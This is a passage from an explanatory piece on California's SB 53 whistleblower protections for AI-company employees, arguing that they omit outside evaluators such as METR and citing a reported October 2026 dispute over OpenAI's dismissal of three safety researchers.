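Many broken promises are visible only to employees. An outside reviewer with a few weeks' access may not know which records to request, while an engineer who works on the monitoring system every day knows where it fails.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who work on serious safety risks for reporting a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The protection covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators such as METR, even though companies increasingly point to them as a check.

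A dispute at OpenAI shows why that omission could matter. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

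The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company has to protect confidential information, and working on safety doesn't entitle anyone to ignore the rules. But for employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator, an obvious way to stay out of trouble is to answer only what they're asked.
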